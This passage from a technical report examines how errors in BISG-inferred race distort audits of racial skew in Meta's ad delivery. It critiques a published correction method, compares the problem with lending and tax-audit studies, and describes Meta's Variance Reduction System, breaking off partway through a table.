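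Suppose the auditor knows only people's inferred race and targets equal numbers labelled A and labelled B. Two error rates matter: p, the share of people labelled A who are not in A, and q, the share of people labelled B who are in A. For the North Carolina voters whom Imana and colleagues labelled with BISG at a cut-off of 0.5, p was 0.503 and q was 0.144.

### No skew, no harm

If S is 1, both ads reach everyone at the same rate, so the labels can't affect the comparison. Imana and colleagues prove this in the first of their two theorems. With 15,000 people under each label and R at 6.5%, the auditor expects each ad to reach 975 people under each label, however many of the labels are wrong. Both audiences appear to be half Black, and the measured skew is zero. Only about a third of each ad's viewers are actually Black, but the error is the same for both ads.

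The result holds on average, so chance can still produce a significant difference in any one audit. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* describes the same pattern in medical research. If errors in recording who was exposed to a hazard are unrelated to who fell ill, they make a real effect harder to detect but do not add false positives. Within this model, an auditor who finds a significant skew with inaccurate labels therefore has no reason to attribute it to label errors.

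### The shrinkage formula

When there is skew, each label covers a mixture of people whom the first ad reaches at different rates. Writing d for 1 − S, the ad reaches members of A at the rate R(1 − d) and everyone else at R(1 + d). The average rates under the two labels are

labelled A: R[(1 − p)(1 − d) + p(1 + d)] = R[1 − d(1 − 2p)]

labelled B: R[q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 + d)] = R[1 + d(1 − 2q)]

There are equally many people under each label, so the share of viewers labelled A is the first rate divided by the sum of the two. Subtracting that share from the neutral ad's 1/2 gives d(1 − p − q) / (2[1 + d(p − q)]). Since the true skew is d/2,

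measured skew = true skew × (1 − p − q) / (1 + (p − q)(1 − S))

The numerator accounts for most of the shrinkage. In the North Carolina sample, 49.7% of people labelled Black are Black, compared with 14.4% of people labelled White. The difference is 35.3 points, which is 1 − p − q. With perfect labels it would be 100 points. An audit compares the two labelled groups, so it can detect a racial difference in delivery only to the extent that the groups differ in race.

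The denominator is a smaller adjustment. When p is larger than q, the audience contains fewer Black people than the auditor intended, so an ad skewed against Black users reaches more people in total. In the example, the denominator is 1.047.

The second theorem states that the measured skew is always closer to zero than the true skew. The formula makes this easy to check. As long as p + q is below 1, the fraction is less than 1 whenever

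p(2 − S) + qS > 0

which is true as soon as any label is wrong. The published proof has a small gap, because it shows only that the measured skew is below the true one when the true one is positive. That leaves open a large negative result. The formula rules this out: if p + q exceeds 1 the fraction is negative, but its size stays below 1 unless every single label is wrong.

A negative fraction means the measured skew has the wrong sign, so an ad reaching too few Black users appears to reach too many. This happens when the share of Black people is higher among those labelled White than among those labelled Black. When p + q = 1, the labels carry no information and the auditor measures zero regardless of the true skew. In the North Carolina sample, p + q is 0.647, so an auditor of Black and White users can at least expect the right sign.

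### One audit worked through

The table gives the expected results with true race and with BISG labels for an example audience of 30,000, where R is 6.5% and S is 0.87.

| | True race | BISG labels |
|---|---|---|
| First ad, viewers labelled Black | 848 | 976 |
| First ad, viewers labelled White | 1,102 | 1,065 |
| First ad, share labelled Black | 43.5% | 47.8% |
| Second ad, share labelled Black | 50.0% | 50.0% |
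| Skew | 6.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Z | 4.07 | 1.39 |

Z is well above the threshold of 1.64 when the auditor uses true race, but falls below it with BISG labels. The auditor then reports no significant skew, even though White users were 30% more likely than Black users to see the ad.

In the first row, the neutral ad reached 975 people labelled Black, and the skewed ad reached 976. Only about half of the people with that label are Black, so the skewed ad's surplus among those who are not Black cancels its shortfall among those who are. This would happen at any value of S. Nearly all of the measured skew therefore comes from the people labelled White.

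These are expected values. In a real audit, chance would move Z up or down by about one, so the auditor would detect this skew about 40% of the time with BISG labels and 99% of the time with true race.

BISG labels with the same error rates would have reduced the measured skew between the DeVry and Colorado State ads from eight points to about 2.7. With 1,500 viewers per ad, Z would have fallen from 4.4 to about 1.5, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

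### How much better labels would help

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names, to label 1.85 million North Carolina voters by race. They assigned each voter to the most probable group instead of using a cut-off. Of the voters labelled Black, 26.1% were not Black, and of those labelled White, 10.7% were Black.

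With these error rates, the audit above would measure a skew of 4.0 points instead of 2.2, Z would be about 2.5, and the auditor would detect the skew about 80% of the time. The two sets of voters are not strictly comparable, because Xin and colleagues used only the 100 zip codes with the most voters. But both sets are from North Carolina, so an auditor can't assume that inferred race has a single error rate in that state.

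The arithmetic can be checked against data in the same paper, which come from car insurance rather than advertising. Xin and colleagues matched each voter to the average premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same zip code. By reported race, premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for Black voters than for White voters. The researchers then replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's reported race, so that it depended only on race, and compared the averages by BIFSG label. The gap shrank to $1.71, or 64% of its true size, close to the 63% calculated from the error rates as 1 − p − q.

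That agreement depends on the replacement. With the actual premiums, the gap between the labelled groups was $3.42, larger than the true gap, because the labelling errors were related to price.

### Correcting the counts

An auditor who knows p and q can invert the formula to estimate the true skew from the measured skew. Imana and colleagues propose a four-step correction, in which only the first step requires data from outside the audit.

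The auditor begins by estimating the error rates on people whose true race is known, ideally from the same population as the audience.

The next step is to solve for R and S. The platform's report gives the rate at which the first ad reached people under each label. Call these rates a and b, and write r₁ for the unknown rate among members of A and r₂ for the rate among everyone else. Each observed rate is a mixture of the unknown ones:

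a = (1 − p) r₁ + p r₂

b = q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂

Two equations with two unknowns have one solution:

r₁ = [(1 − q) a − p b] / (1 − p − q)

r₂ = [(1 − p) b − q a] / (1 − p − q)

R is then the average of r₁ and r₂, and S is r₁/R. Imana and colleagues write the solution in terms of viewer counts, which is equivalent. In the worked audit, the first ad reached 6.505% of people labelled Black and 7.102% of those labelled White. Solving the equations gives r₁ = 5.65% and r₂ = 7.35%, so R is 6.5% and S is 0.87, the same values used to generate the data.

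Both formulas divide by 1 − p − q, so the method fails if p + q equals 1. Epidemiologists have long known of this problem. Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013) note in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* that the matrix method, a similar correction from 1977, has no solution when the recorded data are no better than chance.

The auditor uses R and S to adjust the counts. Of the 15,000 people labelled Black, about 7,455 are Black, and the first ad reaches 5.655% of them, or 422. It also reaches 122 of the 2,160 Black people labelled White, for a total of 544 Black viewers. The same calculation gives 1,429 White viewers, and the auditor drops the 68 or so who are neither. For the second ad, the corrected counts are 625 Black viewers and 1,265 White viewers.

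Finally, the auditor repeats the significance test on the corrected counts. The Black share is 27.6% for the first ad and 33.1% for the second, a skew of 5.5 points. Imana and colleagues obtain a Z of 3.73 and conclude that the correction has recovered the skew that the wrong labels had obscured. They also prove that the corrected counts equal the counts an auditor who knew everyone's race would get.

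The corrected skew is 5.5 points rather than 6.5 because only a third of this audience is Black, and the same S changes the share of viewers less when one group is small. S itself, or (1 − S)/2, is a better measure to report when comparing audits with different audiences.

### The noise that the retest ignores

The jump in Z from 1.39 to 3.73 is suspicious because the auditor has learned nothing new about who saw the ads. The error rates measure how often the labels are wrong, and they would be the same whether or not the platform was biased.

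If researchers know enough about the errors in a measurement, they can remove the resulting bias, but the corrected estimate will vary more than one based on accurate data (Gustafson and McCandless, 2010, *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*).

Medical researchers face the same trade-off when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard correction, which uses the test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). The correction and the formula for its standard error both divide by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a poor test inflates the uncertainty along with the estimate.

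In their example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4% and raised the standard error from about 1.5 percentage points to 3.7. Much of that increase came from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which the researchers estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

In an ad audit, the divisor is 1 − p − q, or 0.353, so the correction magnifies random variation nearly threefold. The count of 976 viewers labelled Black could easily have been 31 higher by chance. The corrected number of Black viewers would then have been 592 instead of 544, and S 0.92 instead of 0.87. The retest ignores this added variation and treats the 544 as though the platform had identified 544 Black viewers, a count that would typically vary by only about 23.

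Retesting with the corrected counts greatly increases false alarms, even though the first theorem showed that uncorrected labels cause no extra ones. If two ads have no skew, the ratio between the two labelled counts for each ad has a random error of about 4.5%. After the correction, the ratio between Black and White viewers has a random error of 12.8%, but the test on the corrected counts allows for only 4.9%. The corrected Z would therefore vary about 2.6 times as much as it should, and would pass 1.64 in roughly one audit in four instead of one in twenty.

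If the test allows for the magnified noise, the corrected skew has a standard error of about 4.7 points. Dividing 6.5 by 4.7 gives a Z of 1.4, almost the same as before the correction, because the correction multiplies the skew and its standard error by nearly the same amount.

The correction is still useful for estimating the size of the skew. The measured skew is 2.2 points, give or take three, before correction and 6.5 points, give or take nine, after it. A reader who saw only the uncorrected figure would probably conclude that any bias is small, but the corrected figure shows that the audit is compatible with no bias or a great deal of it.

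Detecting the skew requires better labels or a larger audience. An auditor with these BISG labels would need an audience of about 260,000 people to reach the Z of 4.07 that true race would give with 30,000.

### The simulations

Imana and colleagues tested the method on simulated ads across a wide range of S. For each value, they calculated Z with true race, with uncorrected labels and with corrected counts. They then looked for values of S at which the skew was significant with true race but not with uncorrected labels.

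At a cut-off of 0.5 and an audience of 10,000, the paper's main text gives this missed range as about 0.74 to 0.92, so an auditor could miss a skew of up to about 13 points. The table uses the ranges from the paper's appendix, which differ slightly for this case.

| Audience | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.73 to 0.91 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| 30,000 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
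| 60,000 | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| 120,000 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.97 |

The upper end of each range is the smallest skew the auditor could detect with true race. It depends on audience size, not the labels, so it is the same across each row. The lower end is the smallest skew the auditor could detect with the labels.

A larger audience narrows the range and moves it towards 1. With 120,000 people and a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor misses only skews between 1.5 and 3 points. Imana and colleagues advise auditors to consider the size of a skew before drawing conclusions about harm. With an audience this large, some of the missed skews may be too small to matter.

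Raising the cut-off to 0.9 with an audience of 10,000 improves the lower limit more than tripling the audience at a cut-off of 0.5. But this comparison overstates the benefit of the higher cut-off, which in practice leaves fewer and less typical people to target.

The corrected Z was above the threshold throughout the missed ranges, but this supports the correction less than it seems to. The ranges are close to what the shrinkage formula gives for expected counts (0.72 to 0.91 in the first cell), which suggests that the simulated ads had no random variation. Without random variation, a simulation can't produce false alarms, so it can't show that the retest produces too many.

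### Uncertain error rates and other limits

Imana and colleagues say that their correction models only the expected labelling error. They treat p and q as exact, although an auditor has to estimate both. In the worked audit, a survey that estimated p to within four points would put the corrected skew between about 5.7 and 7.4 points, a small range compared with the nine-point margin from sampling. Using a value of p from another state could change the result more. The corrected skew would be 4.9 points if the auditor used 0.40 and 9.3 points if the auditor used 0.60.

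The model also assumes that the second ad reaches both groups equally. Imana and colleagues justify the common base rate by the legal requirement that people have a fair chance of seeing ads for jobs and housing. But real ads seldom reach both groups at the same rate, even when their content is neutral. The generic google.com ad in the 2019 study went to an audience that was about 72% Black. If the two ads have skew parameters S₁ and S₂, the same algebra gives a shrinkage factor of

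(1 − p − q) / ([1 + (p − q)(1 − S₁)] × [1 + (p − q)(1 − S₂)])

With the North Carolina error rates, this is below 0.86 for any pair of ads, so the measured skew is still too small. But the second theorem no longer holds for all error rates. Suppose half the people labelled Black are not Black and nobody labelled White is Black. Two ads whose audiences would be 90% and 80% Black with true race would appear to have 83% and 71% Black audiences, so the labels would increase the difference from 10 points to 12.

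The model also has only two delivery rates. Suppose an ad reaches 10% of Black users, 10% of White users and 5% of Hispanic users, and the auditor compares it with an ad that reaches everyone equally. If 10% of the people labelled Black are Hispanic, but only 2% of those labelled White are, the ad will reach 9.5% of the first group and 9.9% of the second. The auditor will measure a skew of about one point against Black users where none exists. In the North Carolina sample, people who were neither Black nor White made up about 3% of each labelled group, so the effect would nearly cancel there, but it might not in California.

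*Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives a similar warning about medical studies. Errors unrelated to the outcome usually pull an estimate towards zero, but with several categories of exposure, the estimate for any one category can move towards or away from zero.

Correcting for several groups at once is possible but requires more informative labels. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tests one such method on the link between race and high income, with race in four classes. Four classes give three independent comparisons, and the race proxy carried about 30 times as much usable variation for one of them as for another. For the best-measured comparison, the estimate was 0.034 with a margin of 0.017, close to the 0.028 calculated from recorded race. An auditor who applied such a method to ads might learn almost nothing about some racial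 differences, even if the method measured others well.

Imana and colleagues left testing the correction on real ads to future work. Their simulations can't show how far off it would be if a platform delivered ads at more than two rates.

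## Testing the assumption that delivery follows true race

The correction that Imana and colleagues propose works only if, among people of the same true race, delivery does not vary with the inferred label. This could easily fail, because BISG infers race from location and surname. Meta's ad models also use location, and a click model may respond to behaviour that goes with a surname, such as reading posts in Spanish. Hispanic users named Diaz probably do this more than Hispanic users named Smith, whom BISG will rarely label as Hispanic.

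### Adding a second effect

Adding this possibility to Imana and colleagues' model takes only one more number. The extension below is not in their paper, and its three cases illustrate the arithmetic rather than estimate how Meta behaves.

Call the original effect of true race t, which equals 1 − S. Then add a label effect, m, which lowers delivery of the first ad to everyone labelled Black and raises it for everyone labelled White. The first ad now has four delivery rates:

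| | Labelled Black | Labelled White |
|---|---|---|
| Black | R(1 − t − m) | R(1 − t + m) |
| Everyone else | R(1 + t − m) | R(1 + t + m) |

A label effect includes anything in delivery that varies with the BISG label among people of the same race, so it does not mean that Meta uses BISG to deliver ads.

As before, the second ad reaches everyone at the rate R, and the auditor targets equal numbers of people under each label. Averaging the rates in each column and comparing the two ads gives

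measured skew = [t(1 − p − q) + m] / (2[1 + t(p − q)])

Wrong labels shrink t, because they group people of different races together, but they don't shrink m, because everyone with a given label gets the full label effect.

The next table uses the North Carolina error rates, p = 0.503 and q = 0.144. The actual skew is the skew the auditor would find in an audience with equal numbers of Black and White people, if each group saw the ads at its average rate in the audited audience.

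| | Race effect only | Both effects | Label effect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.13 | 0.065 | 0 |
| m | 0 | 0.065 | 0.13 |
| Measured skew | 2.2 points | 4.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Actual skew by true race | 6.5 points | 4.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Skew after the correction | 6.5 points | 13.3 points | 21.2 points |

The first column is the worked audit from the previous section, where the correction recovers the right answer. In the last column, delivery does not depend on race among users with the same label. Black users still see the ad less often, because more of them have the label "Black", but the actual skew is small. The uncorrected audit reports 6.5 points, more than double the actual skew. The correction assumes that this figure understates the skew, fits an S of 0.58, and reports a skew almost eight times too large.

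In the middle column, the uncorrected figure is nearly right by luck, and the correction makes it almost three times too large. With these error rates, wrong labels exaggerate the skew once m is slightly larger than t. Imana and colleagues' second theorem rules this out only because it sets m to zero.

The auditor could not tell from the platform's report that the assumption was false. With an audience of 30,000, the first ad in the last column reaches 848 people labelled Black and 1,102 labelled White. An auditor with perfect race data would see the same counts if delivery followed true race and S were 0.87. The correction uses only the two rates at which the first ad reached people with each label, and two rates can't determine R, t and m. In the model, the auditor could get R from the second ad. But two real ads seldom have the same overall reach, even with equal budgets, so the auditor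 can't use one ad's R for the other.

The errors can be worse if the two effects point in opposite directions. Suppose an ad reaches people labelled Black less often (m = 0.13) but reaches Black users slightly more often than others with the same label (t = −0.053). The effects cancel, so there is no skew by true race, yet the auditor measures a skew of 5.7 points. The theorem that wrong labels cause no false alarms therefore also depends on the assumption that delivery follows true race. If t is 0.13 and m is −0.046, the auditor measures no skew, although the actual skew is 5.5 points.

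### Why inferred race exaggerates some disparities

US lenders and regulators argued about this problem before ad auditors did. The federal consumer finance regulator used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a major car-loan company, and some later studies found that BISG appeared to overstate lending disparities. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) set out to explain why.

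They give the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The two neighbourhoods are the same size, and one racial group makes up 70% of the rich one and 30% of the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 points. An analyst who labels everyone by the majority race of their neighbourhood measures a gap of 100 points, because the labels depend only on neighbourhood, as the lender's decisions do. This is a more extreme form of the label-only case.

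In their second example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. In the rich neighbourhood, it approves 80% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of the advantaged group. In the poor one, it approves 30% and 20%, respectively. Overall, the true gap is 10 points in favour of the advantaged group, because more of its members live in the rich neighbourhood, but the labels give a gap of 46 points.

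Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the error when an analyst labels everyone whose probability passes a cut-off. With two races, it simplifies. For each group, the error in its measured rate is

(share of the label that is wrong) × (rate for outsiders with the label − rate for members with it) − (share of the group without the label) × (rate for members without it − rate for members with it)

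The first product depends on differences between races under the same label, which come from t, and the second depends on differences between labels within the same race, which come from m. If the second product is zero, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − p − q, the main factor in the shrinkage formula for ads. Imana and colleagues' result is therefore close to a special case of this one, adapted to shares of an ad's viewers.

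Chen and colleagues tested which part matters more in practice, using about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which applicants had reported their race. The public records contain no names, so the researchers estimated race only from the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract. Labels made with a cut-off overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants. This was mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants living where their own group predominated were approved less often than those living elsewhere, many of whom the labels left out. BISG also uses surnames, so its errors would not be identical, but it too relies heavily on neighbourhood for Black and White Americans.

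Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and left 63% of applicants unlabelled, up from 6.5%. An ad auditor who raises the cut-off, as Imana and colleagues advise, could exaggerate the skew in the same way if delivery partly follows neighbourhood. A low cut-off does not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues found that the error was smaller at 0.5 only because two larger errors happened to offset each other.

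The direction of the error can also change between data sets. *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) used self-reported demographic information that Uber riders and other users of the service had agreed to share for research. According to Imana and colleagues' description of the results, inferred race sometimes understated disparities among these users and sometimes overstated them, but it could still help identify which group was worse off. An ad auditor may likewise be able to say more about the direction of a skew than about its size.

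### Putting limits on the skew

An analyst who doesn't know whether an outcome follows true race or the information used to infer it can calculate the disparity under each assumption. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) prove when the two results are lower and upper limits on the true disparity.

The first answer is a weighted estimate, which counts each person as a fraction of a Black person according to their estimated probability. The second is a line estimate. The analyst plots outcomes against the probability of being Black, fits a straight line, and reads off the difference between a probability of zero and a probability of one. Write Y for the outcome, B for true race (1 if Black, 0 if not), π for the estimated probability and D for the true disparity. In a very large sample,

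weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | π)] / Var(B)

line estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, π | B)] / Var(π)

The first covariance measures how delivery varies with race among people with the same estimated probability. If it is zero, the weighted estimate is right. The second measures how delivery varies with the estimated probability among people of the same race. If it is zero, the line estimate is right. When both covariances have the same sign, the true disparity lies between the two estimates.

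The US tax authority does not know taxpayers' race, so its choice of whom to audit is a useful parallel to ad delivery. Elzayn and colleagues estimated race from names and neighbourhoods for about 148 million tax returns. They concluded that the audit rate for Black taxpayers was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher than for others, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. To check the conditions this range depends on, they matched about 2.5 million returns to North Carolina voter records. Black taxpayers had higher audit rates than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. Among people of the same reported race, audit rates also rose with that probability.

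The second finding counts against assuming that m is zero whenever a system relies on detailed records of behaviour. The US government says that neither race nor place of residence affects which returns it audits. Yet the names and neighbourhoods used to infer race still predicted audits within each race, presumably because they vary with income, family structure and other factors. Meta's ad models have far more behavioural data than a tax return contains, which might let them rely less on such patterns, but they also use location directly.

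These estimators normally need a record of what happened to each person, and Meta doesn't provide one. With only two labels, though, totals are enough. Everyone labelled Black has the same probability of being Black, 1 − p, and everyone labelled White has the probability q. If the first ad reaches people under the two labels at rates a and b, a line through those two points has the slope

(a − b) / (1 − p − q)

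This is exactly the difference between the two racial delivery rates in Imana and colleagues' correction. Their correction is a line estimate, so it also requires that delivery not vary with the label within a race. An auditor can calculate the weighted estimate from the same totals by counting each viewer labelled Black as 0.497 of a Black viewer and each viewer labelled White as 0.144 of one, then dividing by the numbers targeted, counted the same way. The next table adds the weighted estimate to the three cases.

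| | Race effect only | Both effects | Label effect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimate | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 2.7 points |
| Actual skew by true race | 6.5 points | 4.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Line estimate (the correction) | 6.5 points | 13.3 points | 21.2 points |

The actual skew lies within the limits each time, but the upper limit is seven or eight times the lower one, before allowing for chance. In the tax study, the upper limit was only 1.7 times the lower. That study used individual probabilities, which give an analyst much more information than a label that is wrong half the time. In it, 77% of taxpayers had at most a 10% probability of being Black, and another 4.4% had at least a 90% probability.

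The limits also fail if t and m have opposite signs. In the earlier example where the auditor measured no skew, both estimates would be zero although the actual skew was 5.5 points. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) extends the limits to other measures of unfairness and recommends checking the signs on a small group of people whose true race is known. An outside auditor would again need to know which of those people saw the ad.

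Another way to narrow the range is to assume a maximum size for the unwanted effect. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) does this for weighted estimates, using a plausible range chosen by the analyst for the effect of race beyond what BISG captures. In its simulations, modest ranges were enough to include the true error. An ad auditor could do the same with m. Suppose the measured skew is 2.2 points and the auditor is confident that the label effect is in the same direction as the race effect and at most a quarter of its size. The actual skew is then between 4.1 and 6.5 points. Reporting this range would be more honest than reporting 6.5 alone, but the auditor would need some evidence for choosing a quarter.

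### Methods that allow for neighbourhood

BIRDiE, the statistical method that overstated the Democratic share of Asian women, makes a less demanding assumption than the correction for ads. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues developed it in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023). It allows the outcome to depend on both race and neighbourhood, as long as surname doesn't help predict the outcome once those two are known.

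The method works by comparing people with different surnames in the same place. Suppose that in one neighbourhood 62% of people named Smith are Black, compared with 20% of people with some other surname. An ad reaches 5.52% of the first group and 7.2% of the second. If surname itself makes no difference, the only rates that fit are 4% for Black residents and 8% for White residents:

0.62 × 4% + 0.38 × 8% = 5.52%

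0.20 × 4% + 0.80 × 8% = 7.2%

These are the same two equations as in the correction for ads, except that everyone lives in the same neighbourhood, so neighbourhood effects can't distort the result. Thousands of surnames give many more equations than unknowns, and BIRDiE fits them all at once.

BIRDiE can be much more accurate than weighting by BISG probabilities. Among North Carolina voters, the share registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher for Black voters than for White voters. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, while McCartan and colleagues' preferred version of BIRDiE gave 48.5. *ℓBISG* (2026), which tests a new race-estimation method on voters in Florida and North Carolina, also uses BIRDiE and describes BIRDiE's assumption as often more credible than the one behind weighting.

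The assumption fails if a system responds to surnames, or to anything correlated with surname within a race. McCartan and colleagues give the example of country of origin, which varies with surname among Asian Americans. Ads in Spanish or Vietnamese could also violate the assumption. BIRDiE would probably work better for comparing Black and White users, because most of the label effect in that comparison is likely to come from neighbourhood.

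An outside auditor still can't use it, since Meta doesn't reveal how many Smiths in a neighbourhood saw an ad. A cruder option is to leave neighbourhood out of the labels. For this reason, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers race probabilities based on surname alone. An auditor could build an audience from such labels and still use Meta's totals. But surnames alone don't distinguish Black and White Americans well, so few Black voters would pass a cut-off of 0.5, and those who did might not be typical.

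### A check with four groups

An auditor could test the true-race assumption directly in the six states whose voter files record race. No published ad audit seems to have done this. The tax study comes closest, but its researchers could see which individual returns the authority had audited, whereas an ad auditor would have to use region coding.

The auditor would apply BISG to the voter file, using the same cut-off as in the audits the check is meant to support. This sorts Black and White voters into four groups by true race and BISG label. The auditor would then run an ordinary paired-ads audit of Black voters only, with the label taking the place of race. The auditor might list Black voters labelled Black around Raleigh and Black voters labelled White around Charlotte, then repeat the test with the regions swapped. A second audit would do the same with White voters.

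If delivery follows true race and nothing else related to the label, the two ads should have the same share of viewers from each region in every audit, once the auditor has averaged out regional differences. With a label effect, and a neutral second ad, the expected skew is

m / [2(1 − t)] among Black voters

m / [2(1 + t)] among White voters

In the first case above, the check would find no skew. In the second, it would find a skew of 3.5 points among Black voters and 3.1 among White voters, and in the third, 6.5 points among both. The check would therefore distinguish between explanations that an ordinary audit with inferred race can't.

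The auditor should start with a pair of ads known to produce a racial difference in delivery, such as the ads with artificial faces, because two ads that everyone sees at the same rate would pass the check whether or not the assumption holds. But delivery may depend on race-related signals for a photograph and on neighbourhood for an apartment, so passing the check with faces would not justify the assumption for housing ads. An auditor who plans to study job ads in California should run the check with job ads too. Running the same ads to a list balanced by true race would also let the auditor compare the size of the label effect with the overall skew.

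The check needs more viewers than most published audits have had. A label effect of 0.04 would add two points to a measured skew, about as much as the whole skew in the worked audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual threshold of 1.64, the auditor needs about 7,700 viewers per ad in each racial group. Splitting these between the two regional arrangements gives about 3,900 viewers per ad in each run. If an ad reaches 6.5% of its audience, each run needs a list of about 60,000 voters, half of them with the wrong label.

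The Black audit would therefore need about 60,000 Black voters labelled White across the two regions. In Imana and colleagues' North Carolina sample, 14.4% of people labelled White were Black, so the auditor would have to search about 420,000 people with that label. That seems feasible in a large state, though the auditor might have to combine several media markets for each region. With a larger budget, the list could be shorter because the ads would reach a greater share of the people on it.

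The ads would be fairly cheap. In the college study, $50 bought at least 1,500 viewers. At that price, showing each of two ads to 7,700 viewers in each racial group would cost about $1,000. Preparing the lists would take additional work, and testing several kinds of ad would multiply the cost.

A positive result would show that the correction is unsafe for that kind of ad, but not why. To look for the cause, the auditor could choose voters so that both labelled groups come from neighbourhoods with a similar racial makeup. If the skew then disappeared, neighbourhood would be the likely explanation, and labels based only on names might work better. If the skew remained, the cause would more likely be something associated with names.

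A negative result would not rule out a small label effect. With the sample sizes above, the skew by label would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points, even with the Black and White audits combined. Imana and colleagues' correction nearly triples any label effect, so one too small for the check to find could still add about three points to a corrected skew. The result might also not hold in California, where more of the mislabeled people would be Hispanic or Asian.

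Meta could run a better version without buying any ads. It has invited some users to report their race, it knows who saw each ad, and it already uses BISG. For the users who reported their race, it would only have to compare delivery rates in the four groups.

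## Correcting delivery when race is only estimated: Meta's Variance Reduction System

Since January 2023, Meta has used inferred race to change, as well as measure, who sees housing ads. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) came out of a lawsuit that the US Justice Department filed under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022 and settled within a week. According to the department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time. It also stopped offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and agreed to build a system to reduce racial and other disparities in their delivery.

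According to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the complaint alleged that Meta fed information "related to" users' race and sex into the models that choose ads, and that these models made the people who saw a housing ad differ from those eligible to see it. The allegation doesn't necessarily mean that Meta had a race field, because information related to race can be a proxy. Guidehouse, the firm that checks Meta's compliance, states in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that Meta keeps neither self-reported nor inferred race in its user database.

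### Measuring an ad's audience

Meta calls the quantity that VRS reduces "variance", though it is not the variance of statistics textbooks. It compares the groups' shares of an ad's impressions with their shares of the eligible audience:

variance = ½ Σ |share of impressions − eligible share|

The sum runs over four estimated racial groups, or over men and women for gender. Suppose a housing ad has these figures:

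| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of impressions | 12% | 18% | 62% | 8% |
| Difference | −8 | −2 | +12 | −2 |

The variance is half of 8 + 2 + 12 + 2, or 12%. Moving 12% of the impressions from White users to the other groups would bring it to zero.

Meta estimates the impression shares by applying BISG to the surnames and zip codes of the people who saw the ad. It gives a person a racial label if BISG puts the probability for one group above 50%. Meta does this in batches, adds random noise to each batch's group counts, and adds the noisy counts to running totals for the ad. The noise makes it hard to work out any one viewer's label from the totals. It affects the shares less as the ad runs longer, because the errors in different batches partly cancel.

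The eligible shares come from a sample of about 6,000 people who match the advertiser's targeting. Meta weights each person by the number of ads of any kind they saw in the previous 30 days.

### From a shortfall to a higher bid

Whenever a housing ad is a candidate for an ad slot, a neural network called the controller determines whether to raise the ad's bid for that user. The controller for race has two inputs, the user embedding and the sign of each group's difference, which for the ad above would be minus, minus, plus, minus. It doesn't receive the user's race or the size of any difference, so it treats a group that is one point short the same as one that is ten points short.

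If the controller chooses to boost the ad, VRS multiplies the part of its total value that depends on the bid. In the auction from the start of this report, the apartment ad had a value of 0.10 from its bid and 0.02 from its quality score, and lost the first person to a job ad worth 0.14. The multiplier it needed to draw level was

(0.14 − 0.02) / 0.10 = 1.2

VRS doesn't calculate this for each auction. Timmaraju and colleagues used one fixed multiplier for all boosts. They set it from past auction data so that a boosted ad would rank first about 40% of the time.

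They also tested a version that lowers the bid whenever the controller doesn't choose a boost. The fixed reduction sends an ad to the bottom of the auction about 85% of the time, so this version can take impressions away from a group more reliably than it can add them.

Meta trained separate controllers for race and gender, and each has one vote. A tie counts as a decision not to boost, so the system boosts an ad only if both controllers vote for it. Suppose an ad is reaching too few Black users and too few women. For a Black man, the race controller might vote to boost the ad, but the gender controller might not. In the version with reductions, the system would then apparently make him *less* likely to see the ad, even though it is reaching too few Black users.

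### Learning whom to boost from group totals

Meta had no individual race labels with which to train the race controller. It had only the noisy totals for each batch, which it turned into a reward:

reward = impressions to under-served groups − impressions to over-served groups

The controller gives each user a value, and training adjusts the network until the values in a batch add up to roughly the batch's reward. At auction time, the controller boosts the ad for users whose value is positive.

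As a simplified example, suppose that Black users are under-served, everyone else is over-served, and the embedding records only whether a person's behaviour fits pattern X or pattern Y. Two batches of eight impressions, without noise, come out as follows:

| | Users with X | Users with Y | Labelled Black | Others | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
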